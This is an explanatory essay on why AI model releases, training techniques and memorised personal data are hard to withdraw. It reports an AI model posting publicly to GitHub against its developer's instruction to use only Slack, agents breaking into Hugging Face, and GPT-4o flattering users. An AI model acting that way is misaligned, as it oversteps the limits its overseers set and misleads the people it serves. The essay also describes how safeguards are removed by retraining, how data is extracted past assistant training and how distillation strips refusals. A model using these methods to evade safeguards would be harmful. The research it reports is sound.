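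LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline at once. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, after deleting more than 2,000 links. Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and anyone could easily download it until that week, when Runway removed it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why it was still there. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

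The model had been publicly available for 22 months by then, and copies kept circulating after the withdrawal. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a copy on the same site as a mirror of Runway's deleted page. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes an archive copy that another user made after the removal. Someone else converted another copy to work with different software. In January 2026, Replicate, a company that runs models for a fee, still offered Runway's version at about five cents a run.

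Most people who use these copies presumably want ordinary pictures. Hugging Face and Replicate could remove the copies they host but have chosen not to. Only the private copies cannot be recalled, but an offender would rely on those, and a better version doesn't replace them unless their owners want it to. Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022, more than a year before the Stanford report. Users complained, many stayed with 1.5, and the company loosened the filter within weeks.

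A company that keeps its model on its own servers can act much faster. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and minors, the company announced limits on what Grok would generate. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports the announcement but not how well the limits worked. xAI could apply the limits to every user at once, but it could not recall pictures that people had already saved. Thorn warns that AI-made images can cause children further harm and make it harder to identify real victims.

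The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to more than 3,400. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) notes that about 65 per cent of these videos fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of abuse videos made without AI.

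The charity assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, against just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, which is nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* also reports that a British service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in those six months, more than in all of 2025.

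These counts don't show how much harm Stable Diffusion 1.5 has done. The charity counts what its analysts find, so its totals depend on how hard they look, and the published figures aren't broken down by model. Newer tools must account for much of the rise in videos, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that cleaning the data and deleting the official copy did not stop people from using the model, and could not have. Britain has since made it a crime to adapt a model to produce such images or to distribute one adapted that way. The law lets the police pursue people who hold the files, but the police still have to find those people.

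### Do old weights stop mattering?

Being unable to recall a model's weights may be less harmful than it sounds. A 2022 model looks primitive today, and the user who archived Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes it as several major generations behind. Recalling the old file would achieve little if anyone can download something better.

How quickly this happens depends partly on how closely open models follow the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its estimate uses an index that combines results from many tests. The gap on that index was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

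AISI compared models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in longer simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it ran only a few and nobody was defending the networks.

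A lag measured in months can mean a large difference in ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April, and open models had not yet had time to follow. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its hacking index at six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two institutes tested different models in different ways, so their findings don't show that the gap widened.

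The lag also gives companies that can use the best closed models several months to find and repair weaknesses in their software before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Newer open models make older ones less important, but society can't take back the level of ability that open models have reached. If someone erased every copy of GLM-5.2 tomorrow, attackers would use GLM-5.3.

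The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a review of open model weights in July 2024. The agency counted only *marginal risk*, the risk that open weights add beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

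Comparing a model with what people can already do is a sensible way to avoid blaming it for harms that would have happened anyway. It would be odd to restrict a model for giving out information that anyone can find in a library. But the comparison has a weakness when releases can't be undone, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. A series of releases can add up to a large risk even if no single release looked dangerous when officials assessed it.

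The marginal risk of a model can also grow after its release, as people train it further or connect it to better tools. A developer can respond by withdrawing a closed model. Officials who judge an open model at release have to guess how others will modify and use it, and can't reverse the release if they guess wrong.

Some misuse fades over time. An old model that can exploit a software flaw is less useful to hackers once developers have repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair. But in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs for Firefox into working attacks before users received the repairs, for roughly $1,000 each.

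Old model weights remain a concern for making child abuse images, because this misuse doesn't depend on getting past anyone's defenses. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce the same images today as in 2022, and they harm the child in them just as much. An offender may prefer a newer model but doesn't need one.

The permanence of open weights has benefits too. A company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone else, and AISI notes that no provider can change or retire the model while the company depends on it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, for example, users protested. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These benefits are a good reason not to ban open weights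 outright, though they matter much less for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

### Taking the danger out before release

If a developer can't repair a model after publishing it, safeguards have to be built in before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless stand-in questions so that the research would not spread dangerous information.

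The team trained several language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers stored in its weights file. The team trained one model on all the data. For the filtered models, it drew up a list of warning terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, it removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. In a gentler version, a small model checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to about 5 per cent. The screening took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

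The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, which doesn't list possible answers. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as someone who had downloaded the weights might. They trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and earlier studies had found that a few hundred steps or fewer could undo them. The filtered models resisted the retraining through all 10,000 steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly weakened the safeguard that the team used for comparison. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore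 remove such a safeguard by accident.

Filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. The team could reduce this with a second safeguard, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could read the information without the model. That makes a weak model less worrying, but a stronger one might help the person understand and apply the information.

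The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage many more, so the main obstacle may be finding good material. The data and tests used here had cost earlier researchers more than $200,000, which a government could easily afford but most lone attackers could not. The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size. It is not yet known whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the biology that remained.

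Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out abusive language, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise knowledge found in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Abuse images are difficult to prevent this way because a generator can combine two kinds of picture that are each legal. Removing one kind entirely might work, but users of Stability AI's image generator disliked version 2.0 partly because its filter also removed harmless pictures.

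A developer has to decide what to filter from the training data before it knows how people will misuse the model. It can learn some of this by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes, and then train a filtered version to publish. This delays the open version and adds the cost of a second training run. If the developer publishes first, it can use what it learns only for its next model, and anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

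## Techniques that spread through publication, replication and distillation

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can still lose control of the techniques behind the model. Competitors who learn those techniques may be able to build a similar model without the weights.

Much of what developers need to copy a technique is in published papers. Researchers publish to get credit and to let colleagues check and improve their methods, and they can't take a method back once people have read about it. Techniques also spread when staff change jobs. OpenAI credited seven people with its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, helped found its rival Anthropic two years later. Trade secret law can stop employees from taking documents to a new job, but they still take their experience with them. California, where both companies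 are based, won't enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

Learning that a technique works is useful even without the details. A team with twenty ideas can't easily tell a bad idea from a good one that needs another month of work. Once a competitor shows that one of them works, the team can drop the others and keep going through early failures. Anyone who can use a model can also collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called *distillation*.

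### How soon others rebuilt GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI did publish a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size.

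OpenAI knew that others could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the dangers. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model in November. One factor it considered in May was how soon others were likely to publish something similar.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated the full GPT-2 model in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced it and more than two months before OpenAI released it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models. The students adapted public code for a similar model, Grover, and collected their own web pages. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and their attempts to contact its researchers failed. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of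 the tests they tried. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, found replication harder. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he describes problems with Google's chips that were "plainly not documented anywhere" and that he had to solve by trial and error. His model was weaker than OpenAI's.

OpenAI later called its decision to delay releasing GPT-2 in full an example of "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the delay meant that, for about six months, few people outside OpenAI and its partners had a model of that quality. OpenAI used the time to publish samples of GPT-2's writing for researchers who wanted to detect machine-written text.

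A similar delay would be harder to achieve now with a model of that size. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 he trained a model that scored higher in three hours for about $73 (Willison, 2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year.

### How a model learns from another model's answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its best-known form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Researchers now usually call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising the *cross-entropy* between them:

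$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the teacher gives word $i$, and $q_i$ is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, and the student gives them 50, 40 and 10. The loss is about 0.74. If the student copies the teacher exactly, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.38, which is above zero because the teacher splits its probability among several words. Some researchers use a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which subtracts that minimum and so leads to the same training.

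The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the right answer alone. For example, they show the student that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne for the capital of Australia. Hinton and his colleagues use a setting called temperature to make unlikely answers count for more. They also average the loss for matching the teacher with the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer, since a small student can't match the teacher perfectly and does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

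A competitor that uses a chatbot usually sees only the words it produces, not their probabilities, so it trains the student to make those words likely. Over many samples, this has the same effect as training on the probabilities, because a teacher that gives Canberra a probability of 90 per cent will write it about 90 times in 100. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows distillation but doesn't prevent it.

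The student learns how the teacher responds to the kinds of questions the competitor asks. It doesn't get the teacher's weights or any knowledge that the questions don't bring out, and a small student can't learn everything a large teacher can do. If the competitor never asks for anything dangerous, or deletes the refusals before training, the student has no examples of refusing and may not learn to do it. The teacher's refusals keep dangerous information from the student, but general skills such as programming still pass to it and may help with harmful tasks.

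In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a teacher model trained to like owls could pass the preference to a student model trained on its lists of numbers, which contained no reference to owls. This generally worked only when teacher and student had started as the same model, so it is probably less of a concern when one company distils another company's model.

### From o1 to R1 and its cheap copies

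On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said publicly that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model improved when it had more time to think. The company hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from training on it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. It reported that R1 matched o1 on many reasoning and mathematics tests. It also published the weights, under a licence that allows distillation, and a paper describing the method.

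An ordinary language model attempts mathematics and programming problems. A simple program checks whether the answer is right or the code runs, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A first version, R1-Zero, used only these rewards. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples, including about 800,000 in one stage.

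DeepSeek put the cost of this training at $294,000. The final training run of the ordinary model it started from had cost about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips.

OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that its underlying model had learned from web pages containing some OpenAI output. Outsiders can't settle this. Either way, DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, and then published a paper that showed everyone else how to do it.

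DeepSeek had also used R1 to teach smaller models. Two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and programming, and small models learned more from R1's reasoning than from the same reinforcement learning applied directly to them. At about the same time, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington built a model called s1 for less than $50 in computing. They trained an open model from Alibaba for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. It beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent but did clearly worse on hard science questions, which require more knowledge. A thousand examples seem to have been enough to teach it to reason at length, but not to supply the facts it lacked.

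The $50 excludes the far larger sums that Alibaba and Google had already spent on the models s1 relied on. But anyone could now download Alibaba's model or R1, so the next team would not have to pay those costs.

### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

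DeepSeek's total is small by comparison, but it is 150 times the number of examples used to produce s1. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and to grade other answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

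Other developers made similar complaints that February. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, but outsiders can't check its evidence. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long dispute over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. It objects to competitors breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on commercial use in China.

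For everyone else, the risk depends more on what the new models can do and whether they have safeguards. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections, which is plausible, but it reported no test of the three companies' models. It has since tightened checks on new accounts and built systems to spot suspicious patterns. These measures may limit further collection, although Anthropic says new accounts replace the ones it bans. The measures can't remove the answers competitors have already saved or change the models trained on them.

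### A training method that OpenAI could not take back

A technique spread publicly in 2026 when OpenAI's long-running model published a small entry in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and in the part that OpenAI's model worked on, the record goes to whoever needs the fewest training steps.

OpenAI's model devised a method called PowerCool. Training usually ends with a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls so that each step changes the model less. PowerCool lowers the rate along a power-law curve. The contest's rules ask entrants to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed those rules instead of OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack, and opened public proposal number 287.

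Closed proposals stay visible on GitHub, so people could still read proposal 287 after OpenAI closed it. A footnote to OpenAI's July 2026 post lists successive records of 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps that all cite the proposal.

The entry at 2,930 steps came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let Opus and OpenAI's Codex work on the contest for two weeks. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and could read other people's proposals. When Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, neither agent improved on its starting point. They were much better at combining and tuning methods that others had published, and Opus credited proposal 287 in its winning entry.

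Opus beat a 2,990-step record that Prime Intellect calls the "human baseline", but OpenAI lists a 2,990-step record among those that cite its model. If these are the same record, a person built on the work of OpenAI's model before another company's model beat that record.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from PowerCool, because the entries combined many changes. The practical stakes were also low. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, cautions that methods which help such a small model may not help the largest ones. But a reader can remember a method like this and implement it in a few lines of code. OpenAI can list the six entries only because contestants credit their sources, and it can't know who used the method privately.

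### Could AI techniques be forgotten?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, although people often say this is impossible for any technology. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from *tacit knowledge*, which they learn by practice and from one another. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else. If nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge and nobody designs one for perhaps two generations, the skill could die with its last holders. Later engineers would have to reinvent the bomb from diagrams that left a great deal out.

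The Manhattan Project offers some support. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, but within three years its technical staff had grown to about 3,000 because engineering problems that physicists had thought simple turned out to be difficult. The spy Klaus Fuchs then gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. They still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, also reports that one American designer interviewed by the two sociologists had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and given up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

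Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Other countries' first nuclear tests also all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against their argument. They also concede that later builders benefit from knowing that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to build, and that civilian nuclear work teaches some of the same skills. So they claim only a qualified form of uninvention.

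AI developers have tacit knowledge too, as Leahy's undocumented problems show. It takes experience to run thousands of chips together for months and to judge which experiments to trust. Prime Intellect's agents could run experiments all day, but they sometimes dropped a promising method before tuning it properly. In 2025 *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 earlier improvements from the NanoGPT contest. The agents received the previous record's code and, in some versions, a description of the improvement, but they struggled even with detailed hints. The descriptions may have left out something important, or the agents may have been weak, since a year later Opus was setting records.

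But much more of AI practice is written down than was true of bomb design. Many of the speedrun's improvements appeared in no paper, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, but anyone could read them in the contest's public code. A program can be copied exactly, while weapons laboratories struggled to make the same part twice. An AI researcher can also train a model like GPT-2 for $73 and learn the same day whether an idea works, whereas bomb designers could test few of their ideas with real explosions.

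R1's weights make forgetting even less likely. If every engineer who worked on R1 retired, the model would still run, and other developers could use it to train new models. Nuclear weapons knowledge can die out because a bomb can't be used to train new designers, but a model's answers can pass on some of the skill without help from anyone who has it.

The techniques would disappear only if nearly everyone stopped practising them for decades and also lost the files. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to dismantle the production of advanced chips. Chip production is far easier to observe than the spread of an idea, but ending it would also end most beneficial uses of AI. The need for tacit skill slows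 a technique's spread and probably helps to explain why open models trail the best closed ones by some months, but it does little to help anyone withdraw a method that is already in public code.

### Defensive techniques

Methods for making AI safer spread in the same ways and are just as hard to take back. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early method for training AI systems on human judgements. Most large developers now use some version of it to make chatbots helpful and teach them to refuse dangerous requests. A 2025 update trained with the same family of methods made GPT-4o flatter its users, so a technique developed partly for safety can also cause harm.

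Gokaslan and colleagues argued that publishing their copy of GPT-2 would help defenders, because language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Since many others could rebuild the model anyway, they argued, withholding it would mainly handicap the defenders. This argument is reasonable when a model is easy to rebuild, but much weaker when copying it would take a team with rare skills several years, because a delay then gives defenders time to prepare.

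Publishing a technique can also help attackers more than defenders. One person can do harm with a published attack, but a published defence protects only the users of companies that adopt it. Other chatbot makers, for example, could have copied Character.AI's rule for teenagers but did not. Developers can partly correct for this by choosing whom to tell first. Anthropic now shares the technical signs of distillation campaigns with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, so some defenders receive them without the distillers learning exactly what to hide.

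## Personal data that has entered AI models

Personal data often enters an AI model without the knowledge of the person it describes. It then spreads in much the same way as a published training method, though people who publish a method usually want others to use it.

Suppose a choir puts its treasurer's name and phone number on its website. A program that gathers web pages for AI training copies the page, and a developer adds it to a collection of billions of others. Training on the page shifts the model's weights slightly, making the model more likely to produce those digits after the words that precede them. The number ends up spread across the weights, so nobody can find it in the file and delete it. Later a stranger asks the model about the choir, gets the number and posts it on a forum, where another program gathering training data copies it.

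The treasurer can ask the choir to take down the page, and the developer can easily delete it from the dataset. Removing the number from the model's weights is much harder. The exposure can still be reversed, with difficulty, while the model is only on the developer's servers. Once strangers have copied the model, nobody can get the copies back.

### How much models reproduce

Researchers call this *memorisation*. By the usual definition, a model has memorised a string if it reproduces the string exactly when given the text that came before it in the training data. This test can overstate what an outsider could learn from a model, because someone who has the preceding text often has the whole document already. Researchers therefore also study *extractable* memorisation, which counts only what an outsider could realistically get out of the model.

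In an early demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2. Some contained people's contact details, and some appeared in only one training document. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) puts the total at about 600 examples from 40 gigabytes of text, and reports that GPT-J, a larger model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

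*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) confirmed that more training text can be extracted from larger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, seemed to have memorised almost nothing when tested, because its training as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers then found a way past that training and recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in fees.

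Two measurements from 2026 differ on how much personal data models memorise. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested Pythia, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect, on 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6 per cent of them exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7 per cent. The largest model got about a fifth of the email addresses right but few of the phone numbers. Models produced the right area code about five times as often as the whole number, and an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives.

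Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such figures mix memory with guesswork. If the text mentions Anna Berg and her employer's web address, a model can put together her email address without ever having seen it. The team scored how much of each answer the prompt gave away:

$$c = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

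The score $c$ is 0.9 if a page gives a fax number that matches the first nine digits of a ten-digit phone number. Across 32 languages, a model with 13 billion parameters completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. The email addresses it got right had an average $c$ of 0.90, against 0.50 for the ones it missed. The success rate fell to almost zero when the team counted only cases with few clues.

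Subramani and colleagues did not control for clues, so guesswork probably explains part of their higher figure. But a correct guess exposes Anna Berg's address as much as a memorised one does, and deleting her data from the training set wouldn't prevent such a guess. Even a low rate can affect many people. Pythia's training data contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses, 1 per cent of which would be about 126,000.

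Both teams tested older models, because most developers of newer ones don't publish their training data. The evidence on recent models is patchier. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a large collection of European Portuguese web pages and reports that a model trained on it matched no more than six words in a row in over 99 per cent of test documents. This is good evidence that the model doesn't copy articles, but it could still reproduce a name and phone number, which fit within six words. By contrast, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers extracted long parts of copyrighted books from commercial models almost word for word, despite the companies' safeguards.

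The people most at risk are probably those whose details are unusual or appear on many pages. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare sequences and repeated examples among the things that increase memorisation, along with larger models and longer prompts.

### Taking data out of a trained model

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and a formal definition has to compare probabilities. Let $R$ be the model a developer would get by training again without the data, and $U$ the model it gets by altering the old one. Unlearning succeeds if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

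$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ swapped. The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ say how much difference the developer will tolerate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. Suppose a model that never saw the treasurer's number would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it by luck. The altered model's chance could then be at most about 1.1 in 1,000, plus $\delta$.

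Full retraining meets this standard perfectly because $U$ and $R$ come from the same process. It is far too expensive to do for each request, since a single run can cost millions of dollars. A developer can collect requests and leave the data out of its next model, but the current model retains the data until then.

Another method divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. With 20 shards, a developer that has to delete one person's page retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which takes about 5 per cent of the work of retraining all 20. This also meets the definition exactly, because the other 19 models were never trained on the page.

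Sharding saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. Twenty random requests would affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average, and a hundred would affect nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. That may be acceptable for a simple classifier, but a large language model gets much of its ability from training on the full dataset.

Approximate methods adjust the trained model instead. A common one reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, making the model worse at predicting it, while further training on other text preserves the model's general ability. This takes little computation, but usually nobody can prove that the result meets the definition, so researchers have to test whether the data is gone.

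Unlearning methods have mostly done badly in tests. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, describes a test in which researchers recovered 54 per cent of the removed knowledge without access to the weights. The review warns that some tests are so powerful that they can make a model produce facts it never learned, so not every apparent recovery is real. It still concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

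Later training can also undo the removal. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers removed facts from a small Llama model and then retrained it on a few of them, which brought back many of the others. Most of the unlearned models also recovered the removed facts after retraining on harmless material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data. The same harmless training tends to restore the removed content in the unlearned model but ideally not in the other. If only the unlearned model recovers the content, it must have kept some of it.

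Image models have the same problem. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that unlearned models could still recognise slightly altered versions of pictures they were supposed to have forgotten. They argue that this is unavoidable when the data has many dimensions, as pictures do, but propose a training method that reduces it. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), image classifiers could still tell a person apart from others after researchers had removed that person's identity from the models.

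Whether unlearning lasts matters most for models with open weights, because a company that fine-tunes one on its own documents might accidentally restore someone's deleted details. Filtering data before training is harder to undo, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology, but it doesn't help people whose data is already in a published model.

### Whether the law can reach the weights

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, which lets them make an organisation delete their personal data in certain circumstances, for instance if it processed the data unlawfully. If a model's weights contain personal data, the choir's treasurer may be able to demand that the company remove hers from the model. If they don't, she can only ask the company to stop the chatbot from giving out her number.

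*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published by Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2024, takes the narrower view that training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. A model has no entry for a person named Mia Müller, for example, only fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" and a tendency for one to follow the other. People can still ask for a chatbot's inputs and outputs to be corrected or erased. On this view, unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

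The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but argued that such attacks take too much effort to count in law. It pointed out that the $200 cost given in the 2023 study left out the researchers' expertise and time, and the nine terabytes of text they needed to check the results.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, disagreed five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, whether directly from the weights or through questions, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to decide this case by case, and may reach different conclusions about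 a public model and an internal one.

The EDPB's test fits the measurements better. The Hamburg authority's argument about fragments seems too broad, because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers but clearly contains her name. The authority is right that no key can restore the whole training set from a model, but a privacy complaint is about one person's details, and models can reproduce some details exactly. The EDPB's test is difficult to apply, because a developer can hardly check every person in billions of pages.

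Under the opinion, authorities can order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, if the order is proportionate. They can consider the risk to the people affected and whether retraining is feasible. Under the same opinion, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it.

Later decisions have not settled the matter. Germany's federal data protection authority began a consultation in July 2025 and said that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI (2025)). A Munich court treated song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models as lasting copies, but that was a copyright case, and Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* finds the reasoning unconvincing.

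Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its handling of ChatGPT. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, leaving no final GDPR penalty in force against a generative AI company. Even if upheld, the fine would not have removed anyone's data from a model.

### American orders to delete models

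The United States has no national equivalent of the right to erasure. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models that they built with wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*. The reasoning, according to EPIC, an American privacy group, is that a business should not keep profiting from such models.

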